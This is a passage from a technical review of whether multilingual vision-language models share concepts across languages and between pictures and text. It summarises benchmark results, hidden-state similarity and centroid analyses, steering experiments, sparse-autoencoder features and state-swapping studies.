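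Qwen3-VL-8B passed 70.0% of the pairs in German and 72.3% in English. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69.0% and 71.4%. With a margin of error of about three points on each score, neither model shows a clear difference between the languages. Yet in the naming test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had named more than twice as many of the animals found in Germany when answering in English as when answering in German. Its trouble with German names is therefore not a general weakness in German. Either of two differences between the tests could explain the contrast. The captions mostly use everyday words like "elephant", while the naming test required rarer words like "Buchfink". The model also only has to understand the captions, whereas it had to produce the names itself.

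Manea and colleagues gave each model a picture with a correct caption in one language and an incorrect one in another. If the models represented the captions' meaning independently of language, it shouldn't matter which caption was in English. But the 12 models, which included image-text encoders, chose a wrong English caption over a correct German one more often than a wrong German caption over a correct English one. The difference was 9 errors per 100 examples for German and 24 for Azerbaijani, the tested language with the least text online.

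Gemma 3 had the strongest bias towards English, even though it scored about the same in German (58.1%) as in English (56.9%) when both captions were in the same language. A model can evidently perform equally well in two languages and still be biased towards one. Qwen3-VL showed almost no such bias, so English-heavy training doesn't make it inevitable. The bias also depends on how close the captions are in meaning. When the wrong caption described an unrelated picture, the models made few mistakes in any language. The English instructions might have encouraged the bias, but French instructions produced a similar pattern.

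### The same question in fifteen languages

Other researchers measure consistency directly, by putting the same question about the same picture to a model in many languages. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Traveling Across Languages*, built two such benchmarks around landmarks. The first, KnowRecall, has 3,000 multiple-choice questions on the history and culture of 1,500 landmarks, each in 15 languages. A French tourist might photograph Tokyo Tower and ask how tall it is, for example. Write n(A) for the number of questions a model answers correctly in language A, n(B) for the number in language B, and n(A, B) for the number it answers correctly in both. Then

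consistency = ½ × (n(A, B) / n(A) + n(A, B) / n(B))

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in English and 50 in German, with 45 right in both. Its consistency is ½ × (45/60 + 45/50), or 82.5%. The score is not zero when the two languages have nothing to do with each other. If the correct answers overlapped only by chance, 30 questions would be right in both and consistency would still be 55%. Wang and colleagues reported these results, in percent:

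| Model | English | Language of the landmark's country | Other languages | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.8 | 38.7 | 35.1 | 58.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 51.2 | 44.7 | 41.2 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 50.2 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 55.2 | 51.0 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.5 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.3 | 69.2 | 64.4 | 85.9 |

Qwen's overlap is well above what chance would produce at its level of accuracy, so it uses much of the same knowledge in different languages. But it gave a wrong answer in another language to about a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly in one. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since a model that guesses correctly in French can still guess wrong in Greek. Translation errors may explain other cases, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro translated the questions and the researchers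 could not check all the translations.

Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to identify the landmark, translate the question into English and then reason to an answer. With this prompt, GPT-4o improved from 64.4% to 69.0% in languages other than English and the local one, but it also improved from 68.3% to 73.1% in English, so the gap stayed at about four points. Gemini 2.0 Flash's gap shrank from 5.5 points to 2.6, which better supports the idea that the model had knowledge it couldn't reach from those other languages.

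Their second benchmark, VisRecall, has no pictures in the prompt. The model gets a landmark's name in one of nine languages and describes what the landmark looks like. The researchers translated each description into English and used CLIP to score how well it fitted up to 20 photographs. Consistency between languages was 94% to 97% for every model, but the formula compares the scores, not the descriptions, so high consistency doesn't mean the descriptions agree. Scores of 74 in one language and 80 in another give a consistency of 96%, even if one description is about the roof and the other about the windows.

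Models sometimes do better in a language other than English. In KnowRecall, the open models did better in English than in the landmark's local language, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better in the local one. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) reports a stronger local advantage for questions about videos. When the researchers kept the video fixed and translated the question, accuracy was usually highest in the video's own language. The models seem able to use some knowledge mainly through the language in which they learned it.

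Agreement between languages can be very low on culturally specific questions. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) measures how often a model gives the same answer in two languages, whether or not the answer is right. On questions about Mongolian culture, Anthropic's Claude gave the same answer in Mongolian and English 65.2% of the time, and every open model was below 50%. Adding a picture sometimes helped. The open model GLM-4.1 reached 44.2% on questions about Indian culture in Hindi when they included a picture, 13 points more than on a text-only version.

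### Models that understand the picture and the sentence but not the pair

A wrong answer in these benchmarks can mean that the model misjudged the picture, misread the question or failed to combine the two. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested these steps separately in eight open VLMs. It used 192 generated images of two people, one in a red shirt and one in blue, with one doing something to the other, such as pushing, carrying or feeding. It described the actions in German, Turkish, Japanese, English, Korean and Bangla.

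Half the sentences begin with the person who acts and half with the person acted upon. In German, for example, "Den blauen Mann schiebt der rote Mann" means that the red man pushes the blue one, although the blue man comes first. The article "den" marks him as the one being pushed. A model that assumes the first person mentioned is the one acting gets such sentences wrong.

In one task the model saw only the picture and had to say who was acting. In another it saw only the sentence. In the third it saw both and had to say whether the sentence described the picture correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Several models did almost perfectly on the first two tasks and poorly on the third (accuracy in percent):

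| Model | Language | First in the sentence | Picture alone | Sentence alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Japanese | person acted upon | 99.4 | 100.0 | 54.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Turkish | person who acts | 99.4 | 100.0 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Japanese | person who acts | 99.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | German | person who acts | 100.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 |
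| Qwen3-VL-8B | Turkish | person acted upon | 99.0 | 100.0 | 65.1 |

Abtahi and Maksud also compared each model's two separate answers outside the model, counting a match if both named the same person. For InternVL in Japanese, this comparison was 44.9 percentage points more accurate than the model's own joint answer. If the picture and the sentence had produced the same internal representation of "red pushes blue", the comparison should have been easy for the model.

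A bias towards "yes" explains a large part of the gap, however. In the Japanese case, InternVL accepted 99.4% of the correct sentences but also 90.3% of the incorrect ones. Using the other actions to reset the threshold between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy from 54.5% to 87.8%, still about 12 points below the model's performance on the separate tasks. So the model's internal scores mostly separated correct sentences from incorrect ones, but its threshold for "yes" was too low. Telling models to identify both actors before answering did not reliably help, and often made them worse.

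Some failures on the joint task came from misreading the sentence rather than from failing to combine it with the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored only 18.8% on German sentences that began with the person acted upon, but it got only 36.4% of those sentences right when given the text alone. Larger models in the same families did far better. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect in all six languages, and InternVL3.5-38B scored at least 90% on every set of sentences that began with the person acted upon. The images are artificial, and each text-only score is based on just 22 or 24 different sentences, but the test shows that a model can handle a picture and a sentence separately and still fail to relate them. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by giving the context in one language and the question in another.

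### When the answers should differ

All these tests assume that the same picture has the same correct answer in every language, which is doubtful for descriptions. In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) compared captions that people had written for the same 3,600 images, under the same instructions, in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The researchers translated the captions into English and extracted the objects, their attributes and the relations between them.

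On average, captions in two languages had only 63.1% of objects and 39.5% of relations in common. People who share a language also describe pictures differently, so Ye and colleagues compared sets of captions in three languages with sets in a single language. The mixed sets mentioned 46% more objects and 66% more relations. Translation is unlikely to have caused this, since native speakers judged that it preserved 98% of the important information. Captions from two models showed a smaller difference, with 22% more objects in the mixed sets. If a VLM describes a street differently in German and Japanese, it may have learned what writers in each language tend to mention, so the different descriptions don't show that it represents the street differently.

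Manea and Libovický describe a conflict between language neutrality and cultural awareness. Language neutrality requires the same answer in every language, which is right for questions about the Eiffel Tower or the Pythagorean theorem. Cultural awareness can require different answers, for example about what a typical home looks like. A German speaker might expect a tiled gable roof and potted geraniums, while someone in sub-Saharan Africa might expect a house suited to a different climate. Two thirds of the 23 benchmarks in their survey rely on translation and so mainly reward neutrality. Benchmarks with local pictures and questions allow for cultural differences, but their scores are not directly comparable across languages because each language has a different test.

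A species, much like the Eiffel Tower and unlike a typical home, is the same thing whichever language is used, but its everyday names can still mislead. The bird that Americans call a robin is a large thrush, *Turdus migratorius*, while the German "Rotkehlchen" is the small European robin, *Erithacus rubecula*. If a model is shown a photograph of the American bird and answers "robin" in English and "Rotkehlchen" in German, the answers would match according to a dictionary, but the German one is wrong.

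## What measurements of hidden states show

Llama's hidden states might show whether it had identified the chaffinch when it answered "Goldammer". Researchers either compare whole states, usually by cosine similarity, or break each state into features and check which inputs activate the same ones. With both methods, they have found that models share a good deal of content between languages and some between pictures and text. So far, though, they have mostly studied whole sentences and famous things, rather than things like a chaffinch.

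### Photographs and their captions

To test the hub hypothesis on pictures, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 photographs with English captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They ran them through LLaVA-7B, which joins an image encoder to a language model, and Chameleon-7B, which Meta trained on images and text together from the start. For each layer, they computed the similarity between a photograph's hidden state and its caption's, then subtracted the average similarity between mismatched photographs and captions. In both models, matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones. Neither model's training rewards this similarity directly, so it must have come from learning to predict tokens.

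The mismatched captions described other scenes from the same collection, so a photograph of a bird on a branch could pass the test even if its hidden state encoded little more than "animal outdoors".

Wu and colleagues used stricter comparisons for text. They compared 2,233 sentences containing two names, such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", with formal descriptions of who did what. The baseline was the same description with the names swapped, so both versions contained the same words. The correct description was still closer, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance. Similarly, "5+3" was closer to "two plus six", with which it shares no numbers, than to expressions with a different value. The photographs had no such control, which would require captions that mention the right things in the wrong relation, such as a man chasing a dog when the picture shows the dog chasing the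 man.

In a finer test, the researchers gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images and used the logit lens to find the word closest to the hidden state of each of the 2,304 image patches. In some middle layers, the closest word was the name of the patch's colour for just over 20% of the patches. That is far above chance, since the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but nearly 80% of the patches were closest to something else.

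They repeated the test on the photographs. In both models, patches gave more probability to the nouns in the photograph's own caption than to those in an unrelated caption, chosen to share as few nouns with it as possible. They then tested labels for the object in each patch. In LLaVA, the correct label was much more probable than a random one. In Chameleon, this held in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. So although Chameleon places whole pictures near their captions, there is little evidence that it places a patch showing a dog near the word "dog".

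All the captions and labels were in English, so the tests show a link between pictures and English text but don't measure how close a photograph lies to a German or Latin name. Wu and colleagues compared languages for text, using 5,260 Chinese sentences with professional English translations. Translated pairs were closer together than unrelated sentences in all the models they tested, most clearly in the middle layers.

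### The same description in eleven languages

Zheng and colleagues compared languages inside VLMs in much more detail. They took 4,146 pictures with English descriptions from LLaVA's training data and used GPT-5.5 to translate the descriptions into French, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. They ran each description through InternVL3.5-14B and Qwen3-VL-8B and averaged the hidden states of its tokens at each layer, which gave one vector per description in each language. They analysed layers 14 to 27 in InternVL and 13 to 24 in Qwen.

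The nearest vector in another language belonged to the same description 98.7% of the time in InternVL and 97.7% in Qwen, averaged over all pairs of the ten languages. For pairs that include English, the figures were 97.1% and 96.4%.

They also checked whether descriptions have the same neighbours in each language. If the descriptions of a beach and a harbour are close in Japanese, they should also be close in Portuguese. For each language, they computed the similarity of every description to every other and correlated the rankings between languages. The average correlation was 0.76 in InternVL and 0.77 in Qwen, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In Qwen, English agreed best with Spanish (0.84) and least with Hindi and Thai (0.69). German might be expected to fall near French and Spanish, but they did not measure it.

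Despite the accurate matching, the raw similarities between right and wrong descriptions differed very little, because each language has its own centroid. A toy case with two coordinates shows how this works. Suppose the states for three words are

English "dog" = (3, 1)
Spanish "perro" (dog) = (4, 1)
Spanish "gato" (cat) = (4, −1)

The similarity between "dog" and "perro" is 13 / (√10 × √17), or 0.997, and the similarity between "dog" and "gato" is 11 / (√10 × √17), or 0.84. The correct translation scores only 0.15 higher. If English "cat" is at (3, −1), the English centroid is (3, 0) and the Spanish one is (4, 0). Subtracting each language's centroid from its own words leaves "dog" and "perro" both at (0, 1) and "gato" at (0, −1). The similarities become 1 and −1, and the margin grows to 2. The large first coordinate depended only on the language and gave every pair of words a high similarity.

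Subtracting the centroids widened the margin in the real models too, because the similarity of mismatched pairs fell to about zero. That fall is almost guaranteed mathematically. Without the centroid, the vectors in each language average to zero, so positive and negative similarities between random pairs roughly cancel out. The similarity of matching pairs is more informative. It fell from 0.83 to 0.67 in InternVL and from 0.91 to 0.69 in Qwen, whereas it would have fallen to about zero if the languages had shared only a common offset.

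The effect of the centroid differs between languages. These are the results for English and seven of the other languages in Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Language | Similarity of matching pairs | Similarity of mismatched pairs | Nearest vector correct (%) | Similarity of matching pairs, centroids subtracted | Nearest vector correct, centroids subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 99.8 | 0.76 | 100.0 |
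| French | 0.93 | 0.82 | 99.7 | 0.75 | 100.0 |
| Vietnamese | 0.90 | 0.80 | 98.0 | 0.69 | 99.9 |
| Japanese | 0.88 | 0.77 | 97.2 | 0.66 | 100.0 |
| Korean | 0.86 | 0.77 | 95.3 | 0.64 | 100.0 |
| Thai | 0.85 | 0.76 | 88.1 | 0.61 | 99.9 |
| Hindi | 0.83 | 0.76 | 88.6 | 0.60 | 100.0 |

Before the subtraction, more than one in ten searches between English and Thai or Hindi found the wrong description. Afterwards, fewer than one in a thousand did. The states already contained enough information to match the descriptions, but the difference in centroids had obscured it. Hindi and Thai descriptions were still less similar to their English matches than Spanish descriptions were. Either Qwen shares less content between these languages and English, or the machine translations into them were less exact.

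The models apparently processed each description together with its picture, and text tokens can take in information from the image. All eleven versions of a description had the same picture, so some of the similarity between them may come from the picture instead of the words. This weakens the experiment as a test of whether the models represent the words similarly. Running the descriptions without pictures would separate the two effects.

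### Moving the centroid changes the language

If a language centroid mainly marks the language, then moving a state from one centroid towards another should change the language of the answer and leave its content alone. Zheng and colleagues tested this in InternVL with questions in Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese about 200 pictures per language. Write μ(en) for the English centroid and μ(ja) for the Japanese one. The direction from Japanese to English, scaled to the length of the Japanese centroid, is

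d = |μ(ja)| × (μ(en) − μ(ja)) / |μ(en) − μ(ja)|

They added 0.05 d to the states of the text tokens in layers 14 to 27 and left the image tokens unchanged. This changed the states by only about 0.3% of their length, yet every answer came out in English and described the pictures about as well as before.

The researchers then tried to undo the change by subtracting a multiple of d in layers 29 to 39. With 0.10 d, most answers returned to the original language but lost almost all their content:

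| Language of the question | Objects mentioned, original answer (%) | Objects mentioned after the shift to English (%) | Answers back in the original language after the late reversal (%) | Objects mentioned after the late reversal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 54.1 | 55.2 | 70 | 9.9 |
| Korean | 43.9 | 52.5 | 100 | 4.9 |
| Vietnamese | 59.2 | 54.9 | 100 | 9.1 |

The shift to English shows that language and content are largely separable in the middle layers. After a tiny change along one direction in these layers, InternVL could process a Korean question and still describe the picture in English. In the late layers, a change along the same direction could restore the language but not a useful description.

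Zheng and colleagues conclude that a late correction can't recover what the earlier shift had redirected. A simpler possibility is that the late change was strong enough to damage the states, since more than half of the Vietnamese answers became degenerate text. But weaker reversals did not work either. At 0.05 d, only 4% of the answers to Japanese questions and 9% of those to Vietnamese questions returned to the original language. Applying a middle-layer shift towards Korean to an English question would show whether the model can produce Korean words for content it had prepared to express in English.

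A shift towards the German centroid might have made Llama answer in German instead of writing "Mallard". It would probably not have corrected "Goldammer", which is already a German word but names the wrong bird.

### Differences that grow as the model writes

In their main analysis, Zheng and colleagues measured how often InternVL hallucinates, meaning that it mentions objects that are not in the picture. They had it describe 100 pictures in each of the ten languages and divided every description into thirds. Hallucinated objects made up 1.4% of the objects mentioned in the first third, 2.8% in the middle third and 6.6% in the last. In every language, the rate was higher in the last third than in the first.

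They explain this with a "butterfly effect". A small difference between languages in the hidden states changes a word, that word becomes part of the input for the next one, and the differences accumulate until the description no longer matches the picture. The languages do start out close. Just before the answer, the last token of the question drew on nearly the same parts of the picture in all ten languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between the patterns. Judging whether that is high requires a baseline, the similarity for two different pictures. Raw similarities between descriptions were misleading without a baseline of this kind.

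To test the explanation, the researchers compared descriptions that the model wrote itself with fixed, translated descriptions that they supplied. At matching points in each description, they subtracted the centroids and measured how far the states in the other languages were from the English state. From the start of a description to its end, this distance grew by 0.083 more when the model wrote its own text than when it processed the supplied translations. The result held on average in all ten languages and in 71% of the individual cases. With the supplied translations, the states in different languages moved closer together again.

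This comparison can't establish the butterfly effect, because the supplied translations have the same content at roughly the same point. When a model writes freely, it may begin with the dog in Korean and with the sofa in English, so the states should differ because the content does. Hallucination could also rise because a description usually starts with the most obvious objects and moves on to small or uncertain ones, so errors would tend to increase towards the end in any language.

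The better evidence comes from changing the states. Zheng and colleagues split each hidden state into four parts:

h = μ + s + v + n

Here μ is the language centroid, and s is the part that varies in the same way across all eleven languages. To find v, the researchers replaced the picture, kept the text the same, and recorded which directions outside s changed. The remainder is n. Their method, MVP-Steer, subtracts a small share of n and a smaller share of v at each step while the model generates text.

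With this correction, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture fell from 4.5% to 3.9% in InternVL, from 6.0% to 5.5% in Gemma 3 12B and from 6.0% to 5.6% in Qwen. The models mentioned about as many real objects as before. In InternVL, the relative reduction was 13.8%, while equally strong corrections along random directions, or along s or v alone, reduced the share by at most 2.7%. So the leftover part of the state contributes to false mentions, but most of them remained after it was reduced.

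Varying the timing of the corrections gave the butterfly effect some support. Correcting every fourth token with the same total strength was less than half as effective as correcting every token. A single large correction at the first step reduced false mentions as much as repeated corrections did, but it also made the descriptions leave out more real objects.

### Breaking a state into features

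Cosine similarity gives one number for a whole state, so it can't show which content two states share. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds a state x from a few features, is meant to do this. Feature i has a direction d_i and an activity f_i(x):

x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_F(x) d_F

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + c_i)

The vector x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and F is the number of features. Training sets the directions d_i, the weights w_i and the constants b and c_i so as to make the following quantity small on average:

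|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁(x) |d₁| + … + f_F(x) |d_F|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so most features stay at exactly zero for any one input. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

In the toy case, an autoencoder could have the features "English" (3, 0), "Spanish" (4, 0), "dog" (0, 1) and "cat" (0, −1). The state for "perro", (4, 1), is "Spanish" plus "dog", and the state for the English word "dog", (3, 1), is "English" plus "dog". The "dog" feature is active for both words, as we would expect if they shared a concept.

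The best-known examples come from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the states halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the states.

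One feature in the largest SAE responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It was also active on pictures of the bridge. The researchers had trained the SAE only on text, so the SAE could not have learned to group pictures with words, and Claude itself must represent them partly along the same direction. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

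Anthropic's summary of the work describes features for cities, people and other entities as generally responding to images of a thing and to its name in many languages. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the diagram in which a photograph and several names all lead to one concept. However, the evidence is a set of examples, and Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge and three other features for close study because these were easy to interpret. The Wikipedia sentences also mention San Francisco or the strait the bridge crosses, so they don't show that the bridge's name alone would have activated the feature.

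A more serious objection is that features can respond weakly to texts that don't fit their supposed meaning. The researchers asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well about 1,000 of the texts that activated each feature fitted that meaning. Texts that activated a feature strongly were almost always on topic, but the fit got worse as activations weakened. The bridge feature, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, other bridges and sometimes unrelated text. Because weak activations are much more common than strong ones, a typical text that activates the feature may have little to do with the bridge. So if a chaffinch feature were weakly active on "Buchfink", that would be poor evidence that the model represents the two words alike.

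Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. They suggest that weak ones may reflect low confidence or related ideas, or may be errors of the SAE. They also found it hard to measure the opposite failure, where a feature stays inactive on text that fits its meaning. That failure matters more for this question, because a feature could activate only for the bridge and still stay inactive on its name in many languages.

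### One feature for both, or one for each

In image-text encoders, SAEs at first gave nearly the opposite result. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the output vectors of CLIP, two similar encoders called SigLIP and SigLIP2, and AIMv2, a model from Apple that learns by predicting the next piece of its input. They used 600,000 vectors from MSCOCO pictures and captions. For each feature, they computed

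modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A score near 1 means only images activate the feature, a score near 0 means only text does, and a score of 0.5 means both activate it equally. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1. When the researchers weighted features by how active they were, features that respond to a single modality made up almost all of the total.

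These models can still match pictures with captions, because features come in related pairs. For example, an image feature for surfboards is often active on pictures whose captions activate certain text features, and these features have similar directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues call such pairs "bridges". On this view, the picture and the word have two linked representations rather than a single shared one.

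Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that the separation comes largely from the method. Many different sets of features can rebuild the same vectors equally well, and training an ordinary SAE does not favour shared ones. In the toy case, an SAE can rebuild "perro" at (4, 1) exactly, either from "Spanish" and "dog" or from a single feature that points to (4, 1). The activity penalty is 4 + 1 = 5 for the two features but √17, about 4.1, for the single one. If the SAE has spare features, training favours a separate feature for "perro", and the "dog" feature common to both languages disappears. The SAEs that Papadimitriou and colleagues used limit the number of active features instead, which also favours one feature over two. The same reasoning applies to a picture of a dog and the word "dog".

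To choose between the possible solutions, Dhimoïla and colleagues assumed that a shared concept should have the same energy (average squared activation) in images and in text. They added a small term to the training that rewards an SAE for using similar features on a picture and its caption. They compared ordinary and adjusted SAEs on six image-text encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Both kinds gave almost equally good reconstructions, but with the added term, most features responded to both pictures and text. The few features that still responded to only one modality were very active and behaved like a constant offset for "image" or "text", much as a language centroid does for a language.

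The extra term could create the shared features it rewards, so the researchers tested it on artificial data whose true features they knew. When the data contained no features with identical directions in both modalities, the adjusted and ordinary SAEs recovered the true pattern equally well, with an accuracy of about 0.82, so the extra term did not invent shared features. When the data did contain such features, the extra term raised accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52, which is still far from perfect.

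They also removed all single-modality features from the encoders' vectors and tested whether they could still match pictures to their captions. If those features held the meaning separately for pictures and text, retrieval should have collapsed. In five of the six encoders, the success rate changed by no more than about two percentage points. It fell by about 12 points in the smaller CLIP model, so single-modality features still contributed to retrieval in that model. With the ordinary SAE, the same removal lowered this model's success rate by 22 points.

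The reply is convincing on its main point, that a count of single-modality features can't show that pictures and words lack a common representation. It doesn't show that the shared features are the ones the encoder actually uses, because the vectors fit both descriptions equally well. Both studies examined image-text encoders, which are trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. Dhimoïla and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for models that generate text, such as those that failed to name the chaffinch in German.

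### Features that belong to one language

SAEs also find features specific to one language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched for them in Llama 3.2 1B, a small text-only model, using texts in 15 languages. They measured how often each of about two million features across the layers was active in each language. A feature counted as specific to German, for instance, if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the German examples, and less than half as often in any other language.

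Only 540 features passed, most of them in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers, which fits the hub hypothesis. Features shared by two to eight languages fit it less well, because they were most frequent in the middle and late layers, like the language-specific ones.

The language-specific features also affect what the model writes. Suppressing the features for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Activating them could shift the output into that language. The centroids in InternVL have a similar effect, although here the signal is spread over many features.

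The search for language-specific features covered only those active on at least one in ten tokens. This threshold suits general properties of a language, such as its grammar and common function words. A feature for the German word "Buchfink" would be active too rarely to be counted, even if no other language activated it. The small number of language-specific features found therefore doesn't show that nearly everything else is shared.

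### Why rare nouns are harder

It is also hard to tell from any of the measurements so far whether a model links the names of a specific bird, such as the chaffinch, across languages. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, each vector is an average over all the tokens of a description. If two 20-token descriptions of a bird on a branch differ only in one token of the bird's name, that token directly contributes a twentieth of the average. The model could confuse "Buchfink" (chaffinch) with "Gimpel" (bullfinch) and still match nearly every description to its translation, because the other descriptions were mostly about different scenes. A stricter test would use descriptions that differ in a single noun, like the elephant and giraffe pairs that Manea and colleagues used to test answers.

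An SAE can have a feature for a single noun, but it often has none for a rare one. Templeton and colleagues examined which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features in Claude, using 100 to 200 examples from each category. Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often the word appeared in text. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature if it appeared slightly less often than once per N tokens, where N is the number of features that are ever active, about 12 million for the largest SAE. By this rule, a bird mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion active features.

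The lack of a feature doesn't mean the model lacks the concept. Claude could list all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. A model can also represent a rare thing by combining broader features. "Small songbird", "pink breast" and "common in European gardens" might together be enough to represent a chaffinch.

Even when an SAE finds a rare feature, another training run might not. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 vectors, changing only the random starting point. The 512 most active of the 4,096 features were nearly the same each time, with an average similarity of 0.92, but over all features the similarity was only 0.16. Many of the unstable features had a clear but rare meaning, such as yaks.

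If a model has a feature for a particular bird, such as the chaffinch, researchers could find that feature with English text, then check whether it responds as strongly to the bird's other names and to a photograph. If "Buchfink", the German name, activated only a feature for small songbirds, the model would have failed to identify the species from that name. If it activated the chaffinch feature as strongly as the English name did, any difficulty with the German name would more likely lie in the later layers, where the model has to produce the word.

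## What happens when internal states are swapped

Two hidden states can be similar without the similarity affecting the model's output, for example because they share content that no later layer uses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own measurements, since a shared space could be just a by-product of training.

Some measures of similarity also ignore where the states lie. Suppose the English words "chaffinch" and "bullfinch" have the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), while their German translations, "Buchfink" and "Gimpel", have the states (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The German pair is the English pair turned by 90 degrees, so the distance between the two birds is the same in both languages. A measure that compares only distances within each language therefore gives a perfect score. But a later layer that treats (0, 1) as a bullfinch would misidentify "Buchfink" as a bullfinch. Zheng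 and colleagues' comparison of which descriptions were neighbours in each language had this weakness, but their search for the nearest description did not.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* distinguishes "geometric similarity" (the same distances) from "coordinate alignment" (the same positions). In its simplified model of language learning, two languages with the same underlying structure developed similar geometry even when the training texts kept them separate. Their coordinates aligned only when the texts mixed the languages. This alignment is what lets a model apply what it learned in one language to another.

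Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, found similar geometry even in models trained separately. They compared small language models of the same design, each trained on separate texts in a single language. On a scale where 1 means identical geometry, the English and German models scored 0.82 on translated sentences. The average over all language pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the translations. They then used translated sentences to fit a rotation from the English model's space to the German model's. When they copied rotated English states into the German model, it usually gave the English model's answer to a factual question. If a single VLM shares its concepts, a swap inside it should work without a rotation.

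Swapping internal states shows more than measuring their similarity does, because the answer changes only if later layers use the copied state. Researchers also swap states in text-only models, as in *When Meanings Meet* (2026), and in image-text encoders, as in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026).

Swapping internal states can also give misleading results. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that altered states often fall outside the range a model produces naturally. Such a state may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use and still give the answer the researcher expected. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers disagree about how common this is. To be convincing, swap experiments therefore need controls, such as copying the same number of randomly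 chosen components.

### English colour words in place of image patches

Wu and colleagues tested directly whether a word can stand in for part of a picture. They showed Chameleon-7B images with two plain colours. In the patches of one colour, they replaced the hidden states with a vector for a different colour, which they computed from English words. Write o(red) and o(green) for the rows of the output matrix O that belong to the words "red" and "green". To turn red patches green, they set

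h = o(green) − o(red)

at every red patch, from a chosen layer through to the last one. They then asked the model which two colours the image contained. For an image that was really red and blue, the answer they hoped for was green and blue.

The second colour is a control. If the image had only one colour, the model might say "green" because the researchers had inserted that word, without treating it as the colour of anything. If the insertion made the model more likely to say "green" in general, it should also affect the answer about the blue patches, so an answer counted as a success only if it named both the new colour and the unchanged one.

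The test used red, green, blue and black, which gave 48 cases. The success rate depended on the layer at which the replacement began, and exceeded 80% (at least 39 cases) at the best layers. That is high for such a crude change. Every altered patch held the same vector in every later layer, which never happens when Chameleon processes a real image.

The result is also surprising because the logit lens had shown little link between Chameleon's patches and the names of the objects they showed. Both findings can be true, because the swap shows only that the later layers can use an English word vector at an image position. The model may still represent a real red patch quite differently.

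The control also doesn't rule out that the inserted vector, which promotes "green" and suppresses "red", only changes the probabilities of those two words. In that case, the blue patches could still supply "blue", and the model would pass. Wu and colleagues tried questions that need more reasoning, such as which country's flag has the two colours, but Chameleon couldn't answer them even for unaltered images.

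Their experiment with sound is stronger in this respect. The researchers gave SALMONN, a model that takes audio and text, 1,000 recordings of animals and asked whether each animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they added the vector for another animal's name and subtracted the vector for the original animal's name. For example, adding "frog" and subtracting "dog" for a dog's bark should move the answer from yes towards no. The answers shifted in the intended direction, and they shifted further as the change grew stronger. Repeating the inserted word would not have produced this result, because an animal's name does not answer the question.

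All the inserted words were English. If the German word "rot" could not replace "red" in the same experiment, Chameleon would link pictures to English, but not necessarily through a concept that German shares.

### Separating the shape from the language

Gandikota and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B with questions in English, German, French and Chinese. Each picture was a strip of four panels with a different filled shape in each, and exactly one shape was cyan. The model had to name the cyan shape in one word. Without any intervention, it named the right shape in the language of the question every time.

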